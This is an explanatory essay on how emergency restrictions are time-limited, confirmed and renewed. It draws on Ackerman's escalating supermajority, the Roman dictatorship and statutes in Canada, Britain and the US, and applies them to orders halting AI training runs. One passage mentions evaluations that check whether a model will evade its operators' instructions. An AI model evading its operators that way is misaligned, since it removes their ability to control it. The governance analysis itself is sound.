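# Time limits, confirmation votes and rising majorities for emergency restrictions

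## How an emergency measure is given an end

An emergency restriction is a ban or limit on an activity that officials impose quickly, before a full investigation or the usual approval. Examples include a curfew after a bombing and a freeze on a foreign government's bank accounts. Most countries provide for such measures in advance. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter in an economic study of states of emergency, about 90 percent of constitutions have emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. During the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 125 national governments declared one on health grounds.

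The argument for letting one official or a small group impose emergency restrictions is that delay can do harm. A legislature may need days to convene and an investigation may need months, so the first decision is often made with very little information. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) points out that a successful terrorist attack proves that the police and intelligence services missed the plot. They will almost certainly know little in the first days, and mass arrests will sweep up many innocent people. Ackerman would still permit the arrests for a short time, partly to calm the public. Anyone who agrees must also accept that the first decision will often be wrong and that better-informed people need to review it later.

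In practice, an emergency measure may not end for decades. Becky Little, writing for History.com, recounts how a US Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which a president must renew an emergency every year to keep it in effect. In 1979, Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran, ten days after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice of 3 November, the president extended that emergency into its 48th year, on the grounds that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out agreements from January 1981.

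An emergency measure can outlast its original cause for several reasons. Ackerman stresses elections, in which a governing party can tell voters that patriots do not change leaders in a crisis. Other rules may also come to depend on the emergency. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, and Johnson notes in *Permanent Emergency*, an essay for a student-edited law journal, that one reason for extending it is to preserve directives valid only during an emergency. Johnson calls the general difficulty of ending emergencies the "exit problem". Drafters of constitutions carefully specify who may declare an emergency and when, but leave the ending vague. Even a formal ending may not remove the restrictions. France declared a 12-day emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and renewed it for two years. Just before it expired in 2017, Parliament wrote several of the emergency powers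 into permanent law.

Drafters have become somewhat more careful. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a little under 19 percent of constitutions in 1979 both limited an emergency to a set period and required the legislature to approve any extension. By 2017 the figure was 35.9 percent, which still leaves nearly two thirds without that pair of rules. (The count covers constitutional text only, so an ordinary statute like the American act of 1976 falls outside it.)

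But some restrictions last because the danger lasts, so a measure's age does not prove that it is no longer needed. A rule that ends measures promptly will sometimes end one that people still need, while waiting until everyone feels safe will keep some that nobody needs. The choice is hard because the officials who know most about the danger are usually the ones who hold the extra power.

### Seven choices

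A rule for ending an emergency restriction involves seven choices. Drafters can make each one separately, but a lenient choice can undo a strict one.

1. Who may start the measure. In 2017 the head of state could declare an emergency under 129 of 159 emergency constitutions, or 81 percent, up from 59 percent in 1950.

2. How long it runs unconfirmed. Israeli ministers can make emergency regulations that last three months unless the Knesset, the parliament, extends them. Ackerman would give an executive two weeks at most.

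3. Who confirms it. A confirmation vote is the first vote by a wider body on a measure that a smaller body or one official has already put into force. In 2017, 56 percent of emergency constitutions required approval from someone other than the declarer. Usually that is a chamber of the legislature, but sometimes it is only the cabinet, which is hardly a wider body.

4. By what majority. A renewal vote is any later vote to continue a measure for a further period, and the Knesset can renew Israel's emergency by simple majority, a year at a time, without limit. Under an escalating supermajority each renewal needs a larger share of the votes than the last; Ackerman's version climbs to 80 percent. The higher the threshold, the smaller the blocking minority, meaning the smallest group whose refusal keeps a vote from reaching it. In a chamber of 100 where everyone votes, that group is 50 members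 under simple majority and 21 under an 80 percent rule.

5. The default on expiry, which is what happens at the deadline if no decision is reached. The measure may lapse, continue, or change to a weaker form, as when a ban turns into a duty to report. A sunset clause is a rule that ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. American national emergencies work this way, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list by a policy institute at New York University, records that an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. A reverse vote has the opposite effect: the measure continues unless a stated majority votes to end it.

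6. Whether there is a cap on extensions, a total length that no number of renewals may exceed. The Roman Republic capped its dictators at six months. The American act has no cap, which is how the Iran emergency could reach its present age.

7. Whether officials may declare the measure afresh after it has ended. Between 1983 and 2001 US presidents declared an emergency titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations" six times. They revoked the first five. The sixth was still in force in June 2026, on the Brennan Center's list.

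Germany between the world wars shows how these choices interact. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take whatever measures he thought necessary to restore public order. They stood until the Reichstag, the parliament, demanded their revocation. Formally this was a reverse vote with an ordinary majority, but the president could also dissolve the Reichstag and so remove the body that could revoke his measures. In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, the political scientist Rossiter (1948) counts more than 250 separate uses of Article 48 in just over thirteen years. In the last of those years, the government ran on emergency power alone. William Quirk, who introduced the book's 2002 edition, regards the power of dissolution as the drafters' fatal mistake. By 2017, only 15 percent of emergency provisions in constitutions expressly ruled out dissolving the legislature during an emergency.

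### The Roman dictatorship

The oldest well-known attempt to limit how long emergency power lasts is Roman, and writers on the subject still use it in their arguments. The Republic normally divided executive power between two consuls, who served for one year and could veto each other. In a crisis, usually a war, the Senate asked them to name a dictator, a single commander with authority over the whole response. If the consuls could not agree, they drew lots for the right to choose. Ackerman emphasizes that a consul could not appoint himself and that a dictator served for at most six months, with no renewal.

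According to Rossiter, a Roman dictator's term was six months because the early Romans fought only in summer. Custom required him to resign as soon as he had finished his task, and there could be only one dictatorship in a year. While he served, he could call every man in Rome into the army and execute people without appeal in cases that affected the safety of the state, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not begin an offensive war. An assembly voted to confer his authority, but only as a formality. The Romans therefore relied on the choice of the man and the limit on his term as checks, with no confirmation vote of any weight in between.

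The Roman dictatorship worked well, judging by its results. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC, and none of those dictators seized control of the state. Cincinnatus, the most famous, gave up power after fifteen days in 458 BC.

Ackerman and Rossiter both write that no dictator ever broke the six-month limit. But according to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s 2022 summary of Wilson's *Dictator* (2021), some dictators did stay longer, and the limit probably fell into disuse once dictators were in the habit of resigning when they completed their task. Out of 66 cases, Wilson finds one dictator who tried to stay in office beyond the limits of his mandate. If that is right, dictators left office more because their task was finished than because their six months had run out.

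It also mattered that other people could force a dictator out. Rossiter tells of Lucius Manlius, whom the Romans appointed in 363 BC to hammer in a sacred nail, a ritual meant to end a plague. Manlius decided that he had a war to fight, and the tribunes, the officials who protected the common people, forced him out. Devereaux gives similar reasons why dictators generally gave up power. The other magistrates stayed in office, a dictator could not make laws alone, and his soldiers were citizens who would have had to abolish their own assemblies for him. Leaving early also brought prestige.

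A similar doubt applies to the rule that a consul could not appoint himself dictator. Ackerman reasons that it gave the consuls every incentive to resist a dictatorship unless Rome really needed one. But Devereaux knows of only one occasion, in 431 BC, when they ignored the Senate's request for a dictator, and the Romans appointed one roughly every four years, so the rule does not seem to have made dictatorships rare. It did stop a consul from declaring a crisis and taking the power himself, although a friendly colleague could still name him. Rossiter counts four or five cases in which a serving consul or praetor (the rank below) became dictator.

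After 202 BC the dictatorship fell out of use. Rome's wars now ran through the winter and far from Italy, so a commander appointed for six months was of little help. For trouble at home, the Senate instead issued a decree telling the consuls to see that the state suffered no harm, which required no dictator and had no six-month limit. Sulla in 82 BC and Caesar from 49 BC took the old title with no limit imposed by others. The Romans avoided the six-month limit without ever voting to extend it, so anyone drafting a strict cap today has to ask what other powers officials could use instead.

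Ackerman shares the worry behind the Roman office but does not want to revive it. A modern country chooses its most experienced politicians to lead it, he argues, and would be foolish to replace them with a temporary commander during an emergency. He therefore moves the check from the choice of the leader to repeated votes in the legislature.

### Halting the training of an AI model

A training run is the continuous period of computation in which an AI model is trained. For the largest models, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers that determine how the model responds. A model evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into computer systems or will evade its operators' instructions. A training halt is an order to stop, or not to start, training specified AI models. Governments and laboratories now discuss such halts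 because an evaluation may reveal a dangerous ability before anyone knows how to control it, and because nobody can reliably recall a finished model once copies of it have spread. The order would have to be issued quickly, on the basis of incomplete tests, and the halted developer would lose time to its rivals. Emergency restrictions imposed under these conditions tend to restrict too much or too little.

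There are five main views on how an emergency measure should end. The most familiar is that it should lapse on a fixed date unless a wider body votes to confirm it, so that inaction ends the restriction. Ackerman thinks a bare majority is too easy to hold together, and would require a larger one at each renewal. People who worry more about ending a restriction too soon would keep it until someone shows that the danger has passed. International courts offer a different model in provisional measures, which are interim orders that preserve the parties' rights or prevent serious harm until the case is decided, rather than until a fixed date. Sceptics think formal limits do little, because leaders with enough support can renew, replace or ignore almost any rule, and leaders without it have to stop anyway.

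## The case for letting measures lapse unless a wider body confirms them

If a restriction continues until someone repeals it, its opponents must find the time and votes to do so, while its supporters need do nothing. An end date shifts the burden to the supporters, who must assemble a majority to keep the restriction. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, the main theoretical study of the subject, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in this default, since legislators can extend temporary laws and repeal permanent ones. But blocking a bill is almost always easier than passing one, so the default often decides whether a restriction survives.

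The argument is as old as the US Constitution, which lets Congress fund an army for at most two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit in the Federalist Papers, the essays written to win support for the Constitution. He argued that legislators would have to decide again every two years, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents", and that the opposition would alert the public each time. Creating a permanent army would therefore take a series of bad majorities rather than one. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven, because a later Congress could also repeal a plainly harmful law. During a debate on import duties in the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry made the narrower point that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a law with no end date. American emergency powers have had that problem since the 1980s.

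### What legislators learn before the second vote

Legislators usually know more when they vote a second time, so they are more likely to choose correctly. Gersen limits this claim to questions that have a right answer, rather than conflicts of preference, and to cases where the first decision was likely to be wrong. If the first decision was right, the second vote is only a burden and gives opponents a chance to end a good policy. Legislators are usually uncertain when they first adopt emergency restrictions, for the reason Ackerman gives about the first days after an attack.

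Fear is another reason to require a second vote. People tend to overestimate dangers that are new, recent and easy to picture, and they press politicians to act. Some scholars would use cumbersome procedures to slow politicians down. Gersen thinks politicians will often act anyway, and that sometimes they should. A temporary law lets them respond and make the long-term decision after the fear has faded.

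The same reasoning explains why a legislator might vote quickly for a measure they would refuse to make permanent. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and surveillance powers, six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, and about half of the new powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in three sitting days, with a two-year limit and a House of Commons vote every six months. Neither case proves that the laws passed because of their end dates. A critic could also say that an end date helps bad laws pass. Gersen answers that legislators have no reason to judge a temporary law less carefully, but this is hard to reconcile with his worry elsewhere that they may pay little attention to temporary measures because they are temporary.

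The third benefit is that requiring another vote encourages disclosure. The people who want a measure often know more about it than legislators do, and legislators can punish them for misleading statements when they return for the next vote. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop funding after any stage.

His own main example counts against him, because the prospect of a renewal vote did not make witnesses candid. After the 2001 attacks, insurers asked Congress to share the losses from future terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to do so for three years. Industry witnesses had testified that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, whereas private insurers could readily cover natural disasters. But insurers had relied on government help with natural disasters for decades, and had sought similar federal backing for them in three earlier Congresses.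 Requiring the government to publish its reasons before the vote seems safer than trusting it to volunteer them.

Kysar (2011), another legal scholar, goes further and denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen concedes that the record is mixed. Congress extended a hiring tax credit and then made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. Some renewals involve long hearings, while others only change the expiry date.

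Gersen cautions that people behave differently under a rule they expect to end soon. A developer facing a 30-day training halt would probably keep its chips and staff ready and wait, so legislators would learn little about what a long halt would cost. Gersen thinks temporary laws work better when the useful information doesn't depend on how people respond to the law, as with scientific research done in the meantime. Further tests of the halted model would provide that kind of information.

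### Canada's Emergencies Act

Under the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988), the federal cabinet can declare a public order emergency that takes effect the same day. Several things must then happen:

1. Within seven sitting days, a minister must put a motion for confirmation before both the House of Commons and the Senate, with the reasons for the declaration and a report on consultation with the provinces. If Parliament is away, it must meet within seven days. If the Commons has been dissolved for an election, Parliament must meet at the earliest opportunity, so a government cannot escape the vote as Weimar presidents could.

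2. Each House takes up the motion on its next sitting day and debates it without interruption. When the House is ready to vote, the Speaker puts the question with no further debate or amendment.

3. If either House votes no, the declaration ends that day.

4. At any time, 20 members of the Commons or ten senators can force a vote on revoking the declaration. Their House must begin the debate within three sitting days and finish it within ten hours.

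5. The declaration expires after 30 days. The cabinet can continue it for up to 30 days at a time, as often as it likes, but must first review every order made under it and must ask both Houses to confirm each continuation. At that stage either House can strike out individual orders and keep the rest.

6. Within 60 days of the end, the government must set up an inquiry, which reports to Parliament within 360 days of the end.

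The Act sets no date by which the Houses must finish voting. A "no" vote ends the declaration at once, but if a House is still debating, the declaration continues until the thirtieth day. So for the first month, the burden still falls partly on opponents.

That gap mattered in 2022, when truckers protesting against COVID-19 restrictions blocked border crossings and the centre of Ottawa. The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February (Courthouse Libraries BC, 2022). Banks could then act without a court order to freeze the accounts of people involved in the protests. Two days later, a minister tabled the motion to confirm the declaration, the reasons for it and the consultation report (openparliament.ca). The Commons voted to confirm the declaration on 21 February. The same day, the Conservatives filed a motion to revoke it, signed by more than 20 of their members (openparliament.ca).

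The Senate began its debate on 22 February. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the *Emergencies Act*, observers expected a vote as early as that evening, but several senators challenged the government and the debate continued. On 23 February the government revoked the declaration, nine days after issuing it. The Speaker of the Commons later explained that the Conservatives' motion was valid when filed, but that the declaration had ended before the House returned (openparliament.ca, 2022).

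Supporters of confirmation votes can point out that the government had to give its reasons within two days and that the emergency ended three weeks early. But these dates don't show whether the government feared losing in the Senate or no longer needed the powers. Because the government revoked the emergency, the Senate never voted on it. A government that expects to lose can always withdraw first, which protects the public from a longer restriction but does nothing for people whose accounts the banks have already frozen. The compulsory inquiry is useful for that reason, since it follows a revocation as well as an expiry.

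### The British act that ministers did not use

The United Kingdom's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is stricter. If the need is urgent, a senior minister can make emergency regulations on almost any subject, including bans on travel and on "other specified activities". The minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a break that would last more than five days, it must return within five days. Even approved regulations end after 30 days, and the two Houses can amend or cancel them sooner.

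Ministers may, however, make new regulations when the old ones lapse. An amendment before MPs at the committee stage in February 2004, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004), would have ended any series of regulations after 90 days and barred new ones for the same emergency. The Act contains no such limit, so ministers can keep a restriction going indefinitely as long as both Houses approve it every month.

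The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) describes how ministers imposed the English lockdowns under a different law, a public health act of 1984. Regulations under that act can last as long as the minister specifies, and Parliament cannot amend them. Ministers used an urgency procedure to bring 86 sets of regulations into force immediately.

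Ministers gave several reasons for avoiding the 2004 Act. Michael Gove, then a senior Cabinet minister, said it was for a "bolt from the blue", not a slowly approaching pandemic. Lord Bethell, a health minister, told the committee that the government would have risked losing in court. His concern had some basis, because ministers may not use the Act where an existing law would do the job without serious delay. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, was not persuaded. The committee wrote that emergency powers are "lent, not granted" by the legislature. It accepted that remaking regulations every month would have sent them to Parliament in rapid succession or in large quantities, but it thought ministers should have accepted similar checks voluntarily.

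The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 reserved its broadest power for the last resort and attached its strictest checks to it, which gave ministers a legal reason to use the older law with weaker checks. The Romans had bypassed the six-month dictatorship in much the same way. Ministers could also avoid a confirmation rule for training halts if another statute let them stop a training run without a vote. The British government is now reviewing the 2004 Act, but the three priorities in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) concern local resilience, mayors and central government's own arrangements, not Parliament's vote.

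### Expiry with nobody to confirm

A measure can have an end date without involving any wider body. Under Article 15 of the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on the spread of disease, the Director-General of the World Health Organization can issue non-binding temporary recommendations to governments during an international health emergency. These expire after three months unless renewed, according to *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law.

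The Director-General also decides on the renewal. An emergency committee of experts meets first, but its mandate is only to advise, according to a WHO slide presentation (2023). Temporary recommendations on COVID-19 guided governments from January 2020 to May 2023, according to WHO's *Report of the Review Committee regarding standing recommendations for COVID-19* (2023). Under the three-month limit, that implies at least a dozen renewals. For mpox, the Director-General issued a revised set in June 2025, and WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) records that he agreed with the committee's advice. The limit probably does some good, since it makes the Director-General consult experts and restate the case, but the decision stays with the office that issued the advice. That may be enough for non-binding advice, but a binding order from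 an international agency to halt training would need a stronger check.

The US National Emergencies Act has the same weakness, because presidents renew their own declarations, and the powers involved are much stronger. Its drafters relied on a second check to make up for this. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the original act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which required a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature.

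The Supreme Court removed that check in 1983, when it struck down such provisions, known as legislative vetoes, in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. The Court held that Congress could overturn an executive decision only in the way it makes any law, by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. A president who wants an emergency to continue will veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

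In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused the money. Clear majorities in both houses voted to end it, by 248 to 181 and 53 to 36. The emergency continued because overriding his veto required two thirds of the votes cast, which would have been 286 and 60. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain a veto and keep a president's emergency in force. Gerry had described this difficulty in the First Congress.

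A lapse rule would let an emergency end without Congress having to override a presidential veto, and it would not revive the legislative veto. The emergency would expire under the terms of the statute unless Congress approved it by passing an ordinary law, which the president would gladly sign. To continue an emergency, the president would then need a majority in both houses, rather than the just over a third of one house that is now enough to sustain a veto.

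### Reform bills in Congress

The Cato Institute recommends that new emergency declarations expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that each renewal require another vote and last a year. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, which would allow 30 days, passed a Senate committee in 2019 with 18 Republican cosponsors. In December 2021 the House passed the Protecting Our Democracy Act, a wider package with a 20-day limit. Neither bill became law in the Congress that considered it, and in November 2026 the president could still extend the Iran emergency by notice, without a vote.

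The ARTICLE ONE Act would not have changed that last example, because it exempts emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions. According to Cato, more than 90 percent of modern declarations rely on that law. The argument for the exemption is that Congress would otherwise have to hold many hurried votes on sanctions that hardly anyone opposes. To avoid this problem, Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center has proposed that new sanctions declarations run for 90 days before needing approval. Congress would then renew all continuing programmes once a year in a single vote, with amendments allowed only to remove particular programmes.

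### Deadlines and holdouts

The main objection to lapse rules is that a deadline gives power to anyone who can delay. As the date approaches, supporters urgently need the last few votes, and the people who control those votes can demand something unrelated in return. In a US budget dispute in late 2018, by Cato's account, President Trump refused to sign any spending bill without $5.6 billion for the border wall, and part of the government shut down. Similarly, many insurance policies were due for renewal on 31 December 2001, but senators went home without passing a terrorism insurance bill, largely because of a dispute over limits on lawsuits. If a training halt lapsed in this way, training would resume even though nobody had decided that it was safe.

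Defenders of lapse rules reply that spending bills gave holdouts unusually good opportunities. A spending bill has room for almost any concession, and its failure closes government offices, so a threat to block it is powerful. A vote to confirm one emergency measure can be much narrower. In Canada, the motion concerns a single declaration, and members cannot add a bridge or a tax break to it. Delay is also harder if debate must continue without interruption. In the US Senate, 41 members can usually hold up a bill by filibuster, so Congress would have to write an exception into the law. Kysar notes in *Dynamic Legislation* (2019) that lawmakers have already developed procedures that can remove the filibuster and other barriers. Holdouts also exist without a deadline, since 34 senators can keep an emergency going under the present National Emergencies Act.

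I think the reply succeeds against most of the objection, but not all of it.

Narrow rules cannot stop a member from trading a vote for a promise made elsewhere. Under a simple majority, though, if one member demands too much, the government can turn to any other member of the chamber. It has fewer alternatives as the required majority grows.

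## The case for a larger majority at each renewal

Ackerman wants a government to be left with few alternatives. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001 and was thinking mainly of preventive detention, which lets the police hold suspects without the evidence they would normally need.

Under Ackerman's schedule, the executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a simple majority of the legislature confirmed it for two or three months. The first renewal would need 60 percent of the votes and the second 70 percent, and each would last two months. Every renewal after that would need 80 percent. The 80 percent threshold would first apply after six or seven months, and he expects few emergencies to survive it. Drafters could choose three-month intervals, a slower rise or a lower final threshold, and he thinks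 almost any version would be better than the present rules.

Some constitutions require a large majority to begin an emergency but not to continue it. In Germany, two thirds of the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, must agree before the country enters a "state of defence", which then continues until both chambers vote to end it. Ackerman would instead make an emergency easy to begin and hard to continue. He expects at least half of any legislature to back the government just after an attack, whatever civil libertarians say, so he sees no harm in a one-sided first vote.

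A government that lost a renewal vote might declare a new emergency the next day. To prevent this, Ackerman would carry the threshold over to the new declaration. If the failed renewal needed 80 percent, the new declaration would need 80 percent too. The requirement would fall to 70 percent after two months, then to 60, then to 50.

The government might also hide its mistakes. A prime minister who needs opposition votes has more reason to keep the stories of wrongly arrested people secret than one who can rely on party loyalty. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The chair would also be an opposition member, chosen by the governing side from three nominees. In the United States, the "opposition" would be whichever party did not hold the presidency, even if it controlled Congress, because the president commands the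 security services. The committees would see every document immediately and decide how much to publish. They would report to their colleagues before each renewal vote, in secret session if necessary.

Finally, a government could declare an emergency only after a major attack had actually occurred. Security services always describe threats as serious and mark their reports top secret, so a leader could point to a "clear and present danger" at almost any time, but a major attack is much harder to invent. Ackerman rejects a numerical test, such as a thousand deaths, and would let the legislature judge whether an attack was big enough and likely to lead to others. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) gives the example of India in the 1970s, where Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing, although no catastrophe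 had occurred.

### Reasons for raising the threshold

Detention does more harm the longer it lasts. Someone the police hold for a week can usually return to their old life, but someone held for six months may lose their job and many of their friends. Ackerman concludes that a longer detention needs wider agreement, rejecting the view that the wrong lies in the arrest and does not grow with time. By itself, this argument shows only that legislators should ask for stronger reasons at each renewal, which a simple majority could also do. He adds that legislators who have approved an emergency several times will stop treating it as exceptional, and that a rising threshold prevents a bare majority from making it permanent.

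The threshold also limits what a governing party can gain from an emergency at an election. At 80 percent, even a small opposition can end the emergency. If the opposition lets it continue, the government holds its powers with the opposition's consent and can hardly tell voters that it alone is protecting the country.

A president who will need opposition votes in two months also has a reason to restrain the police now, because reports of abuse will lose some of those votes. Ackerman expects prosecutors to start sorting strong cases from weak ones during the emergency, because they must release everyone they cannot charge when it ends and will want to avoid an embarrassing mass release.

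Legislators who dislike the emergency can support it at first and oppose it later. Ackerman imagines one who says that two votes for the emergency are enough, praises the president for restoring control, and then votes no. The renewal fails with 79 votes in favor and 21 against. A legislator could make the same speech under a simple majority rule, but under an escalating supermajority far fewer legislators need to vote no to end the emergency.

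If all 435 members of the House of Representatives voted, 88 could defeat a renewal that needed 80 percent. Ackerman cites a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, for the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act. It shows that comfortably more than 88 House members, 115 in all, sided with the group on 80 percent of the 15 issues it scored. But the same Congress passed the PATRIOT Act overwhelmingly, so a member's general record on civil liberties is a poor guide to how they will vote while the public is frightened.

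### Three rules compared

Suppose a legislature votes on a measure every two months. Support starts at 85 percent and drops by five percentage points before each later vote. The table compares Ackerman's thresholds with a rule whose threshold stops rising at 60 percent and with a simple majority at every vote.

| Vote | Support | 50-60-70-80 rule | 50-then-60 rule | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
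| Start | 85% | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Month 2 | 80% | Continues (needs 60%) | Continues (needs 60%) | Continues |
| Month 4 | 75% | Continues (needs 70%) | Continues | Continues |
| Month 6 | 70% | Ends (needs 80%) | Continues | Continues |
| Month 8 | 65% | | Continues | Continues |
| Month 10 | 60% | | Continues | Continues |
| Month 12 | 55% | | Ends | Continues |
| Month 14 | 50% | | | Ends (needs more than half) |

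The 50-60-70-80 rule ends the measure at month 6, six months earlier than under the 50-then-60 rule and eight months earlier than under a simple majority. The measure still clears 70 percent at month 4, so it ends at month 6 because of the final step to 80 percent.

The results depend heavily on how support changes. If it falls by 15 points each time, both supermajority rules end the measure at month 4 and a simple majority ends it at month 6, so the choice of rule matters little. If support settles at 65 percent, the 50-60-70-80 rule ends the measure at month 4 and the other two never do. An escalating supermajority therefore makes the most difference to a measure with solid but not overwhelming support.

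If support stays at 85 percent, the measure passes every vote under all three rules and can continue forever. Ackerman thinks modern societies are too divided to sustain that level of agreement unless terrorists keep succeeding. He may be right about mass detention, but whether he is right about restrictions on foreign governments or unpopular industries is less clear. Some of the American sanctions programmes that presidents now renew by notice have so few opponents that they could probably win 80 percent of Congress every year.

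The example also shows a gap in the rule about new declarations. When the measure ends at month 6, 70 percent of legislators still support it. At month 8, a new declaration would need 70 percent support and have only 65. At month 10, support would be 60 percent, which would be enough to pass it. Ackerman's scheme would still require another attack first, but a legislature that copied the thresholds and adopted a looser trigger could bring the restriction back four months after it ended.

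### South Africa and Poland

According to Ackerman, South Africa was the first country to put an escalating supermajority in its constitution. The drafters wanted to prevent a repeat of the continuing emergency rule of the apartheid years. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs the votes of "at least 60 per cent of the members". That threshold is a share of all members, not of votes cast, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

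Ackerman welcomes the provision but thinks it stops too low. After the 1999 election, the African National Congress held 266 of the Assembly's 400 seats. Sixty percent is 240, so the party could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without a single outside vote. A 70 percent threshold would have forced it to find 14 votes elsewhere, and an 80 percent threshold 54. The right threshold therefore depends on how many seats the largest party usually wins, and a figure that works in one country may do nothing in another. (Section 37 did not get its test during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the government used a disaster-management law instead.)

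Poland took a different approach after its own long emergency in the 1980s. On the cabinet's recommendation, the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days. The Sejm, the more powerful chamber of parliament, can annul it by an absolute majority. It can also approve one extension of up to 60 days, so an emergency cannot last more than 150 days, however many members want to continue it.

Ackerman admires the Polish drafters' concern with ending emergencies but regards their limit of one extension as a serious flaw. The powers end on schedule even if attacks continue, and officials who believe that lives depend on those powers may keep using them illegally. A rising supermajority requirement allows the powers to continue if nearly everyone agrees that the danger is real. Ackerman takes 80 percent support after six months as good evidence that the emergency is genuine. But someone who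 remembers how popular harsh measures can be may prefer the Polish rule, the only one discussed here that would end a measure with steady support of 85 percent.

### Tribe and Gudridge's objections

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004) think the whole scheme is misconceived. They expect some early declarations to look like false alarms in hindsight. The public may then conclude that the government is protecting itself in case something goes wrong, or giving the police powers they had wanted anyway. Later declarations would become a fairly empty ritual, like the colour-coded terrorism alerts of the time.

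Tribe and Gudridge also think politicians would find it hard not to declare an emergency once the law allowed it. If an attack on a shopping mall killed a dozen people and the attackers escaped, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it did not count as an emergency, even though it was nowhere near the scale of September 2001. If a suicide attack killed thousands, politicians would be under similar pressure, even though everyone involved had died and there might be nobody left to detain. Tribe and Gudridge add that several months is not a short time. If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

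Ackerman replies that legislators would not treat the votes as a ritual, because they would have to answer for the results. Curfews and mass arrests anger constituents, and after 45 days or so detainees would begin to emerge and denounce their treatment. Legislators would have to face these people before each new vote. He also points out that nothing happens under the National Emergencies Act if Congress neglects its six-monthly reviews, whereas under his rule the emergency would lapse. This answers the worry about empty votes well, but it does less to address the worry about labels. The first vote is the hardest to refuse and needs only a simple majority, so the higher thresholds could shorten an unnecessary emergency but would not prevent one.

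The most damaging objection is that the extra powers would come at the wrong time. Much of the work that prevents terrorism is dull and continuous, such as translating intercepted messages and sharing files between agencies. Tribe and Gudridge therefore call the emergency constitution "broad where it needs to be narrow", and they also think it too brief. If extra powers of surveillance or detention can stop an attack, a government needs them more before the attack than after it. Terrorists could also learn from a public timetable when the powers were due to end.

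Ackerman answers that the risk rises after a first attack. Competent terrorists will prepare several attacks before carrying out the first, since planting people and explosives becomes harder once the country is on alert. Holding many suspects for some weeks, before the security services know which of them matter, might catch the few who are planning the next attack. He cites Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and seems to have planned to bomb eleven airliners next. But he acknowledges that intelligence agencies expected a second attack after September 2001 and that, without classified information, it is hard to know why none came. Tribe and Gudridge, who like Ackerman had few cases to go on, observe that attacks since then had been either almost simultaneous or far apart, which would make an emergency of several months poorly timed.

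They also disagree about the voting rule itself. Citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Tribe and Gudridge warn that groups who largely agree tend to move towards extremes, that doubters keep quiet, and that repeated votes and supermajority rules may make both problems worse. A government that needs 80 percent might then stir up more support instead of moderating its policy. Ackerman replies that Sunstein's evidence comes from juries, whose members are new to such decisions, while politicians hear competing arguments all day and answer to different voters. He also notes that nobody thinks the two-thirds rule for overriding a veto makes overrides more likely. That seems right, but the comparison is limited because overriding a veto is a single decision, while renewing emergency restrictions takes a series of votes in a frightened country.

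There are also two ways around the rule. First, if a renewal failed with 75 votes in favour and 25 against, the majority could repeal the whole statute instead, because repeal would need only a simple majority. Ackerman hopes legislators would hesitate to repeal a law that an earlier Congress had passed in calm times to restrain panic, but he admits there is no guarantee. Second, a president with broader powers under older laws would never ask for the limited emergency. In his reply, Ackerman agrees with another critic, David Cole, about this, and says the new statute would have to repeal those powers. British ministers' use of the 1984 public health act during the pandemic suggests he was right to insist on it.

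### Detainees and companies

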